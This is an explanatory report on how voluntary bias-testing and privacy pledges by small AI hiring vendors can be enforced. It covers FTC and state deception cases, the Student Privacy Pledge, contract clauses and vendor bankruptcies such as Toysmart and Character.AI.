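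The promise about human review is the hardest one for the people it protects to enforce. An employer can't easily claim that the vendor misled it about reviews its own recruiters are supposed to do. Applicants might also rely on the promise, but they don't choose the software, and the deception test centres on people's decisions about a product.

Whether the vendor has deceived anyone also depends on when it deletes the sentence from its website. If it stops testing in April and deletes the sentence in September, it has misled anyone who read the sentence in between. If it deletes the sentence on the day it stops, new buyers read nothing false, and the FTC would have to argue that the vendor misled existing customers who had paid in advance. Deception law doesn't by itself require a vendor to keep testing.

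### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule that closely fits pledges. A company can mislead consumers by announcing that a code of conduct binds it and then breaking a commitment in the code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always illegal. Since September 2026, companies that advertise future environmental performance to consumers have also needed a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks, but this requirement doesn't cover promises about bias.

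In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority no longer has to go to court before fining a company for misleading consumers. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and could ruin a company of twelve people.

Both sets of rules protect consumers, as does the European rule on sustainability labels, so employers would have to rely on narrower rules about misleading advertising to businesses. American law is more useful to employers here because the FTC has brought cases over statements to organisations such as school districts.

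### A pledge designed for enforcement

The closest precedent for a pledge by small technology vendors is the Student Privacy Pledge, which relied on deception law from the start. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and a software industry association created it in 2014 for companies that sell technology to schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) describes it as a "voluntary, public, and legally enforceable statement" with a dozen commitments on how companies collect, use and share students' data. Nearly 500 companies signed the pledge.

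Before letting a company sign, the organisers' staff read its privacy policy and terms of service to see whether they matched the pledge, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*. At that point 436 companies had signed, and the organisers had received well over 1,000 applications since June 2016, so signing was not automatic. But staff checked only what companies wrote, so a company with well-drafted policies and poor security could pass.

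Pfeffer-Gillett (2018), in *Peeling Back the Student Privacy Pledge*, compared the pledge with the privacy policies and terms of a sample of signatories and concluded that noncompliance "may be a significant and prevalent issue". The study did not examine how companies handled data, so it may have missed companies that broke the pledge despite having compliant policies.

Critics also thought that companies could keep the pledge without protecting students much. The digital rights group EFF argued in 2016 that definitions in the fine print undercut the commitments. The organisers called its analysis confusing and denied that there were loopholes, in Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Loopholes?* They rewrote the pledge in 2020, but Ferrari, writing for EFF, found similar problems in the new version:

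- It exempted "de-identified" data without defining the term, so a company might replace a pupil's name with a number and keep the rest of the profile.
- It covered only products meant for schools, and was unclear about whether a company had to design a product for schools or only market it to them. A school might trust everything a signatory sold.
- Several commitments gave way if a school or parent consented, and schools could consent on parents' behalf.
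- Nobody regularly checked whether signatories complied.

Vague definitions also weaken a deception case, but less than one might think from Ferrari's criticism. The FTC would ask how a reasonable school would have understood the pledge, and a school that read "we protect student data" would probably not expect the company to keep a profile of each pupil, identified by a number. The lack of enforcement was more damaging. Ferrari counted 66 consumer privacy cases at the FTC since the start of 2018, none of them mainly about students.

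The organisers were reluctant to remove anyone. In 2018 they placed the College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam, under review after an investigation found it was selling student data. They reinstated it a year later. It kept its good standing even after Consumer Reports found in 2020 that it was sending student data to advertising platforms, as Keierleber (2022) recounts in *Illuminate Education pulled from ‘Student Privacy Pledge’ after massive data breach*. The organisers argued that removing a company could leave users with less protection, because the pledge would no longer bind its future conduct. This is a reasonable argument, but a scheme that always follows it has no sanction for companies that break the pledge.

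### What happened to Illuminate Education

Illuminate Education sold software for tracking students' grades, attendance and behaviour, and claimed that 17 million students relied on it. In December 2021 a hacker got into its systems with the credentials of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The hacker copied unencrypted records, some of which described students' disabilities and disciplinary incidents.

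On 8 August 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate from the pledge, the first company it had removed. *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) explained that Illuminate would not state that it had encrypted all student data. The forum also referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York. Doug Levin, a school security specialist, told Keierleber that the organisers had acted because of the press coverage and that he didn't expect stricter enforcement. At the time, no regulator had enforced the pledge.

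The regulators took more than three years to act. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that took effect in October 2025, required Illuminate to pay $1.7 million, about $1 for each New York student whose data the hacker took, and to commission independent security audits for several years. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the state's findings.

New York used the pledge as evidence. The settlement quotes the pledge's promise of a security programme and a 2016 blog post in which Illuminate wrote that signing would give parents and educators "confidence that data privacy safeguards are in place". A company that has written this would find it hard to argue later that the pledge was immaterial to its customers.

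The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc.*, filed in November 2025, also cites the pledge among the company's public promises. Illuminate settled that case for $3.25 million and paid another $150,000 to Connecticut.

The FTC took a different route in *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*, relying on Illuminate's own privacy policy and its contracts with school districts and never mentioning the Student Privacy Pledge. It accuses the company of deceiving people about its security and about how quickly it would report a breach, and puts the number of affected students at 10.1 million. It quotes the policy's statement "We protect your data like it's our own", which would probably be too vague to support a case alone, along with more definite statements about security measures.

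The FTC finalised its order in June 2026 by a vote of 2–0. Illuminate must run a proper security programme, delete data it doesn't need and stop misrepresenting its practices. Marashlian, in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, notes that the order carries no financial penalty, but PolicyRisk's *FTC Nabs Illuminate Education in Deception Settlement Deal* reports that the company must pay for an independent security assessment every two years for ten years.

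The pledge helped two states show that Illuminate had misled people, but they would very likely have acted without it. New York law specifically requires school vendors to encrypt student data, the state's officials were already investigating before the referral, and Illuminate had made similar promises in its contracts. The three-year wait is discouraging for anyone hoping for quick action over a missed bias test, which would be much less visible than a breach affecting millions of children.

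By then the Future of Privacy Forum had retired the pledge (on 25 April 2025), explaining that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014. These laws apply whether or not a company has signed a pledge, and many demand more than this one did. In *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025), the organisation's John Verdi adds that the pledge wasn't written to deal with AI. The organisers say signatories remain bound for data they collected while they were members. A promise about data can therefore outlast the scheme, unlike a promise to run future tests.

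### Small firms that falsely claimed to be members

The FTC has pursued obscure companies much more readily for falsely claiming to belong to a scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the US. American companies can join such a scheme by certifying to the US Department of Commerce each year that they follow certain privacy principles. The three schemes so far have been Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and, since 2023, the Data Privacy Framework. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can treat a false claim of membership as deception.

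The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases under the first two schemes, 39 of them under Safe Harbor. The companies listed include Google and Facebook, as well as Just Bagels Manufacturing, Golf Connect and a racing school. Some closely resemble the example vendor, such as SmartStart Employment Screening and the facial recognition company Trueface.ai. Trueface.ai settled over a false claim of Privacy Shield certification, according to the FTC's *Trueface.ai, In the Matter of*.

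Small companies were at risk here because the falsehood was easy to find. The FTC (2023) explains that in many of the cases, a company had let its annual certification lapse but still called itself a member. Others had never finished applying. An official could prove either falsehood by comparing the company's website with the government's list of members, without visiting the company or testing its product. A missed deadline for publishing a bias result would be just as easy to prove.

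Penalties were usually mild, with companies agreeing not to misrepresent their membership of any privacy or security programme run by a government or an industry body, and normally paying nothing. Some orders also included duties about data. According to the FTC, EmpiriStat had to keep protecting the data it had collected as a member, or return or delete it.

Even these cases numbered fewer than five a year between 2009 and 2023, and they have since become rarer. In 2023 the FTC said it would concentrate on companies that broke the schemes' privacy rules and leave most false claims of membership to the Department of Commerce. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024) found that the FTC had not yet issued any decisions under the new scheme, though it was investigating several members. The Department now runs spot checks, sends companies questionnaires and refers problems it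 can't fix, according to an official at a conference covered by IAPP (2026).

### Cases against AI vendors

The FTC has also brought cases over claims about AI products, including five it announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. It requires a company to have reliable evidence for a claim before making it, according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026). A vendor that advertises "unbiased" software without testing it is therefore breaking the law even if the software is fair.

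The case most like the example vendor's involves IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision settled, and the order forbids it from making such claims without proper testing.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than a coin toss if half the texts are AI-written (Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, 2025). Workado had to notify its customers of the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report every year for four years (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, 2025). It must also keep the test data behind its claims (Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice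 About Boastful Advertising*), but it paid no fine.

Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that accessiBe, which claimed its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, agreed to pay $1 million.

States can bring similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. The case shows that a state may act on behalf of business customers when a vendor makes a technical claim they cannot easily check.

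Federal policy has since become friendlier to AI companies, but not to false advertising. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. In December 2025, for example, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* similarly reports that the agency's leaders prefer established legal theories to novel ones. If a vendor says it tests every quarter but doesn't, that is a conventional case of deception, even though it involves AI.

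Under this approach, a vendor that sells biased software and promises nothing has less to fear from the FTC than one that sells the same software and promised to test it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the example vendor to replace its three promises with "we care about fairness". Buyers can counter this advice by giving vague statements no credit. They can also treat a precise public promise as slightly reassuring in itself, because the vendor has accepted a legal risk it could have avoided.

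### State laws that reward a voluntary framework

A few states give companies a legal advantage for following a voluntary framework, usually one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes guidance on managing AI risks.

Texas has the clearest example. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids a few harmful uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law also offered a defence based on recognised frameworks, but legislators postponed its start date, so a vendor that cites it should be able to say which version now applies.

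Older data laws do something similar. Ohio gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised standard such as ISO 27001, and Tennessee's privacy law has a defence for companies that follow NIST's privacy framework.

These laws give a vendor a reason to keep a promise such as "we follow the NIST framework", since a vendor that breaks it could lose a defence in court. That reason is weak for bias testing, because NIST's framework, like the ISO standards, sets no maximum gap in pass rates. The Texas law also covers only intentional discrimination, so a vendor whose model is biased through carelessness could deny intent without relying on the framework. Following a framework also doesn't excuse a false statement about testing.

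### What an order would cost an unknown vendor

An FTC case against any particular small vendor is unlikely. DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and its article in February 2026, or about four a year. If 1,000 small AI vendors were breaking a published promise and all four of a year's cases were against them, each vendor would face a 0.4% chance of a case that year.

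The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but an order can still be expensive. Suppose the example vendor spends $100,000 on lawyers and compliance and, like Workado, has to write to all its customers, which tells them about the breach. If eight of the 40 leave because of the letter, and each would have brought in $75,000 of profit over three years, the vendor loses another $600,000.

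The expected loss is 0.4% of $700,000, or $2,800, while the vendor saves $60,000 a year by not testing. The yearly chance of an FTC case would have to be about 9% for that risk alone to give the vendor a financial reason to keep its pledge.

State attorneys general add to the risk. Several laws allow California to seek up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offence. If a court counted one violation for each of 40 customers, the penalty under one of those laws could reach $100,000. But a state office with many possible cases will probably choose one with more victims or more obvious harm.

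These odds improve a great deal if somebody gives the regulator a case with the evidence already gathered. A scheme that refers a vendor with a record of its dated promises, missed deadlines and refusal to answer has done much of the investigators' work. The FTC told the British government in 2023 that it would give priority to referrals from self-regulatory bodies about the data-transfer scheme. Advertising referrals often lead companies to change their claims without any formal case. The Illuminate referral suggests that the process can still be slow, though, and a twelve-person vendor could close before a three-year case ended.

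As in TRUSTe's case, a second offence could cost far more. By 2023 the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order was $50,120 per violation. If the example vendor lied again to all 40 customers, the maximum would be about $2 million, or a year's revenue. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for violating an earlier order. A buyer can search the FTC's website for a vendor's name in a few minutes, and any order it finds is worth reading closely. An order is a mark against the vendor's character, but it also makes the promises it covers much more expensive to break.

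## Writing the pledge into a contract that outlasts a sale or failure

Under deception law, the example vendor can stop testing for bias if it also deletes the promise from its website, so a buyer who wants the tests to continue needs a contract. A contract also lets the buyer act without waiting for a regulator.

Two common clauses in a vendor's standard contract can cancel a pledge once the customer signs. Under an "as is" clause, the vendor gives no assurances about the product. Under an "entire agreement" clause, the written contract replaces anything the two sides said earlier, which may include the promises on the vendor's website.

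### What AI vendors' contracts usually promise

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) explains that most AI contracts are modeled on contracts for ordinary online software, which cap the vendor's liability and make the customer responsible for how it uses the product.

AI vendors' terms also seem harsher than other software companies'. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout, reports that 92% of AI contracts claimed more rights over customers' data than the service needed, compared with 63% across the market. Only 17% promised that the product would work as documented, compared with 42% of online software contracts. State of AI, a website that summarises the same data, adds that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of online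 software vendors.

The usual liability cap is low. Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, found in its 2026 data that 96% of online software agreements capped liability at one times the customer's fees. If an average customer of the example vendor sued over skipped bias tests and won the full $50,000 allowed, the vendor would still have saved $10,000 by skipping them.

Many contracts also exclude liability for certain categories of loss. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), these usually include lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, although the law doesn't let vendors exclude everything. If rejected applicants sued an employer and the employer settled for $400,000, the vendor could argue that the settlement was an indirect loss. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover such claims, may not help much either.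 Honigman's *AI insurance gap* reports that most vendors' liability caps apply to indemnities too.

Small vendors have to accept similar terms from their own suppliers. Reworked reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its output, and that they typically cap damages at twelve months' fees. If the example vendor pays $100,000 a year for its model and the model turns out to be biased, it could recover about $100,000 at most. A customer that demands unlimited liability for the model's faults is therefore asking a twelve-person vendor to accept a risk that its far larger supplier refused.

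These figures mostly describe the terms vendors offer, and customers can sometimes negotiate better ones. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that AI clauses have no settled market standard yet. Some vendors promise never to train on customers' data, for example, while others reserve broad rights to use it, so a vendor that refuses to change such a clause can't fairly claim that everyone else accepts it.

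### Six clauses to ask for

The table shows how a buyer could turn the promise of quarterly bias tests into contract terms. The last column shows whether each clause mainly affects the chance of discovery (*q*), the chance that somebody acts (*r*) or the vendor's loss (*L*). The amounts and deadlines are invented.

| Clause | Possible wording | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | We run the test described in the annex every quarter, on the version you are using. | Raises *r* |
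| Testing | We send you each result and its underlying data within 30 days. You may run your own test once a year, and again if a result is late. | Raises *q* |
| Notice of changes | We tell you 30 days before we change the model, and send you a new test result before the switch. | Raises *q* |
| Refund and termination | If we miss a test, we refund 10% of your yearly fee and you may leave without penalty. | Raises *r* and *L* |
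| Liability cap | If we break these terms, we owe you up to three times your yearly fee. | Raises *L* |
| Insurance | We keep $1 million of cover that includes discrimination claims, and tell you if it lapses. | Makes payment more likely |

A **warranty** is a promise in the contract that something is true. It raises *r* because the customer has to show only that the vendor missed a test, not that the website misled anyone. Copying the pledge's wording into the contract is safer for the buyer than linking to it, because the vendor can edit a web page. EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, suggests countering an "as is" clause with measurable service levels.

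The vendor can fairly refuse to promise that its software is free of bias, because the outcome depends partly on who applies and what pass mark the employer sets. Stanford Law School notes that vendors also object to rigid warranties because AI is probabilistic. This is a good reason not to guarantee a result, but a vendor can still promise to run a test.

Setting a deadline for each report makes it obvious when one is missing. A right to see the underlying data also makes it risky for the vendor to forge a report. The vendor can fairly refuse unlimited audits or access to other customers' applications, but a yearly test with invented applicants doesn't require either.

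A vendor can't always give customers 30 days' notice of a change, because an urgent security fix can't wait that long and the vendor's own supplier may retire a model at shorter notice. In those cases, the vendor can reasonably offer to give notice as soon as it knows of the change. It should refuse to give customers a veto, because 40 customers with vetoes could stop it from ever updating the product.

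**Refund and termination.** Customers are more likely to act on a breach if they can get a refund and leave, but many subscriptions make this difficult. Lexpert's *Tariffs a significant concern in procurement agreements* describes a 2026 review in which 60% of subscription terms renewed automatically, usually for another year, and 40% didn't let the customer leave without cause during the first term.

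The vendor can fairly ask for two weeks to deliver a late report, but not for a second chance if it forges one. The refund should be a reasonable estimate of what the missing test was worth to the customer, because American courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment.

A **liability cap** of three times the yearly fee would be $150,000 for an average customer. The vendor can fairly resist paying for problems the employer caused, such as a recruiter ignoring a bias warning. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) suggests separating risks the vendor controls, risks both parties share, and risks the customer creates by modifying the system.

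Insurance helps a customer get paid, but policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If the owners knowingly skipped the tests, they might have to pay the claim themselves, and the customer might get nothing if the owners couldn't pay. Many policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the customer should ask whether cover would continue after the vendor closed. A small vendor can fairly refuse to buy a policy if the premium would exceed its profit on the contract.

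Only the employer can enforce the six clauses, so they don't protect applicants unless it does. The contract could give applicants the right to sue, but a twelve-person vendor whose customers reject 120,000 people a year would have good reason to refuse.

### The full calculation for the example vendor

Every input in this calculation is invented. As before, the vendor saves $60,000 a year by skipping its bias tests and loses $75,000 in profit each time an average customer leaves.

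| | Website pledge only | Contract with testing rights, refunds and termination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery (*q*) | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that somebody acts (*r*) | 20% | 80% |
| Loss if they do (*L*) | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Does the pledge bind? | No | Yes |

With only a website pledge, *L* is the profit from four customers that leave. The contract adds a $5,000 refund to each of the 40 customers, or $200,000 in total. The 30% allows for forgery, since a dishonest vendor could send invented results and hope that no customer examines the data or runs its own test.

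The contract makes the expected loss 100 times as large, mostly because *q* is 15 times as high. Testing rights alone would raise the expected loss to only 30% × 20% × $300,000 = $18,000, because customers who discovered a breach would have no new right to leave or claim a refund. Refund and termination rights without testing rights would raise it even less, to 2% × 80% × $500,000 = $8,000.

The vendor breaks even when *q* × 80% × $500,000 equals $60,000, which happens when *q* is 15%. If customers seem likely to discover skipped tests more often than that, the vendor has a financial reason to run them, so a buyer doesn't have to believe the figure of 30%.

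### Owners who can't lose much

The calculation assumes that the owners would bear the whole $500,000, but they may not have that much to lose. Limited liability normally protects their homes and savings, so the most they can lose is what the company is worth to them. That could be very little even with $2 million in revenue, because twelve salaries might use up most of it.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company could cause $10 million of harm but has assets of only $1 million. Its owners lose the same $1 million whether the harm is $1 million or $10 million, so they spend too little on preventing it. If *A* is the most the owners can lose, a pledge binds when

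saving from breaking the pledge < *q* × *r* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*)

If the example vendor's owners can lose only $200,000, their expected loss from breaking the promise falls to 30% × 80% × $200,000 = $48,000. This is less than the $60,000 they save by breaking it, so the same contract no longer gives them a financial reason to keep the promise.

A higher liability cap wouldn't help, because the owners would still lose only $200,000 even if the contract made the vendor liable for $5 million. The customers could instead raise the chance of discovery above 37.5%, or the owners could put more at risk. If the founders personally guaranteed another $100,000, the expected loss would be $72,000 and the promise would bind again. Founders can fairly refuse to risk their savings on an employee's honest mistake, so a reasonable guarantee might cover only forged reports.

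Shavell has also studied laws that require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. A buyer can ask for similar requirements in a contract, but insurance restores the owners' incentive to be careful only if the insurer checks on the vendor or charges careless vendors more.

The problem is worst when a vendor is close to failing. Owners who hope to sell their company for $10 million have a lot to lose, especially if a buyer would ask to see the test records. After a bad year they may have almost nothing to lose, just when saving $60,000 is most tempting. A customer should ask for the vendor's accounts every year and take a late test report seriously. Paying quarterly in arrears also helps, because the customer can withhold money rather than ask a bankrupt company to return it.

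### When the vendor changes its terms or its owner

Some online contracts let the vendor change the terms by posting a new version. A buyer can ask for a clause that requires both sides to sign any change and says the signed contract overrides anything online. A vendor with 40 customers may reasonably want the same terms for all of them. It could reserve the right to make changes that don't weaken the promises, and let customers leave with a refund of prepaid fees if it makes any others.

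Deception law offers some protection for data a company has already collected. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC considered it unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. It's harder to see how this would help an employer whose vendor openly announces that it will stop testing for bias next year.

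If a purchaser buys the vendor's shares, the company still exists and its contracts continue, but the new owner can immediately delete the website pledge. If it buys only the software and the customer list, it generally takes on only the contracts and debts it agrees to accept.

An American vendor that reorganises under Chapter 11 bankruptcy can usually keep a contract, transfer it to a purchaser or reject it. A purchaser that takes over a contract must accept its duties along with its benefits, so a promise in the contract is more likely to survive than one on the website. If the vendor rejects the contract, the customer joins the other unsecured creditors in claiming damages and may recover very little.

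US law generally overrides clauses that end a contract if the vendor goes bankrupt, and customers often need the court's permission to end a contract once a bankruptcy case has begun. A right to end the contract after the vendor misses a test is more useful, because the customer may be able to use it months before the vendor files for bankruptcy.

### Toysmart's customer list

Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers that it would never share their personal information with anyone else. It stopped trading in May 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale. Toysmart displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal, and TRUSTe alerted the FTC, which sued in July.

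The FTC soon agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the whole website and only to a company in a related business that agreed to follow the original privacy policy. Commissioner Orson Swindle objected that the FTC shouldn't allow any sale. Dozens of states also opposed the plan, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve it before a buyer had appeared. In early 2001 a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

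The promise held in the end, but mainly because regulators intervened and a rich owner paid to avoid embarrassment. When Toysmart tried to sell the list, it had nothing left to lose by breaking the promise.

Under a 2005 change to US bankruptcy law, a court must consider the circumstances and give an independent privacy ombudsman a chance to advise before it approves a sale that breaks a company's policy against transferring customers' personal information. Many companies have since avoided this requirement by reserving the right to transfer data in a sale or bankruptcy, so a buyer has reason to check a vendor's policy for that clause.

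The 2005 rule also has a large gap for hiring software. It protects only information that people gave the bankrupt company when they got something for personal or household use. Employers buy the example vendor's software for business, and applicants get nothing from the vendor, so the rule probably wouldn't cover job applications.

### Character.AI's chats

Character.AI let people talk to AI characters, some of which played therapists and doctors. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets free of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets included its users' chats.

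It is less clear whether Character.AI had promised not to sell user data than it was in Toysmart's case. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, quotes the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" because it also suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

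The chatbots themselves had been much more definite. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one playing a therapist assured testers that whatever they shared would stay between them. A vendor should therefore check what its product tells users about their privacy, because users may rely on that more than on a policy they never read.

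A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of user data. The draft contract that Character.AI filed in early November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI then chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The judge allowed the choice only if the company named the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

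The contract both sides signed on 16 November included promises about users' consent and age checks, but Character.AI made them to the purchaser, and they expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the purchaser made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterwards.

Later that month, 42 attorneys general objected. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reported more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Duncan (2026) points out in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the purchaser wouldn't have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms, or at least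 to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a higher bid and somewhat different terms.

| | November contract | December winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | $24.7 million in cash, and over $32 million in total |
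| Accounts of users under 18 | Included | Excluded, along with their data |
| Other users' accounts and chats | Included | Included |
| Purchaser's privacy duties after the sale | None | A public statement of commitment |

The cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Character.AI set out most of the other December terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney separately won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, but not the chats, for $20 million.

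Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around 31 December if the judge approves them. The attorneys general want the purchaser to keep the original privacy commitments.

Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says the chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their accounts and characters. That is a reasonable argument, since many users would be upset to lose them. Excluding minors is also an improvement, though a child who gave a false age may have an account that looks like an adult's.

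However, the company's assurance that the new owner "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" is another voluntary pledge unless the court's order or the final contract makes it binding. The example vendor's applicants would be in an even weaker position, because 42 attorneys general are unlikely to notice when a twelve-person company sells its files.

### Clauses that survive a change of owner

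An employer can prepare for a vendor's sale or bankruptcy by including clauses for it in the original contract. These clauses may not all hold up in every court, so the employer should have a lawyer check them.

- **Ownership of data.** The employer keeps all rights to its applications, and the vendor may use them only to provide the service. A bankrupt company generally can't sell rights it doesn't have.
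- **Early deletion.** The vendor deletes each application 90 days after the hiring decision, unless the law requires someone to keep it, in which case the employer keeps the copy. This may be the best protection of all, since nobody can sell a file that no longer exists.
- **Successors.** The promises bind anyone who takes over the contract, the software or the data.
- **Notice of a sale.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before any data moves, so that the employer can retrieve its files and have the vendor's copies deleted.
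- **A right to leave.** If a new owner won't confirm the promises in writing, the employer may leave within 90 days and recover its prepaid fees. A vendor can fairly refuse to let a customer block the sale itself, because that could make the company almost impossible to sell.
- **Survival.** Duties about confidentiality, deletion and test records continue after the contract ends.
- **Suppliers.** The vendor obtains matching duties from the companies that run its model and store its data, because copies there could outlast the vendor.

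These clauses protect data better than they protect a promise to keep testing. A new owner can meet a duty to delete files at little cost, but quarterly bias tests will stop once the product shuts down.

### Buyers with no bargaining power

An employer that pays $50,000 a year may not be able to get any of this alone. The vendor might reasonably decide that one customer isn't worth weeks of negotiation, and the employer might not want to pay for a lawyer.

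Joint purchasing helps with both problems. Ten average customers provide a quarter of the example vendor's revenue, so the vendor would find it hard to refuse them all. The group's members can also split a lawyer's fee for drafting the terms and the cost of an independent bias test. Employers that compete with one another should get advice on competition law first, particularly if the group would buy a large share of the market.

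A group can also agree that a breach against one member lets every member leave, so even one careful member can protect the rest.

American school districts can share contract terms without buying together. The Student Data Privacy Consortium publishes a standard agreement with an optional offer attached. If a vendor signs both with one district, other districts can accept the same terms by adding their signatures. The example vendor could make a similar offer to employers, and might welcome not having to negotiate 40 different contracts.

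Other standard terms include the GovAI Coalition's template agreement for AI vendors and Common Paper's contracts, which are free to use. In March 2025, a European network of public buyers published updated model clauses for AI, with a fuller version for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Each would need an annex describing the bias test, since general terms can't specify how many applications to compare.

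A buyer that has to accept the vendor's contract unchanged can still limit what it could lose. It can pay monthly, even if that costs slightly more, and note the last date for cancelling before an automatic renewal. It can ask the vendor by email whether the promises on the website apply to its account, and keep the reply. It can remove applicants' names before sending their applications, which gives the vendor less to misuse and keeps the names from affecting the model's output, although an address or a university can still be a clue to someone's race.
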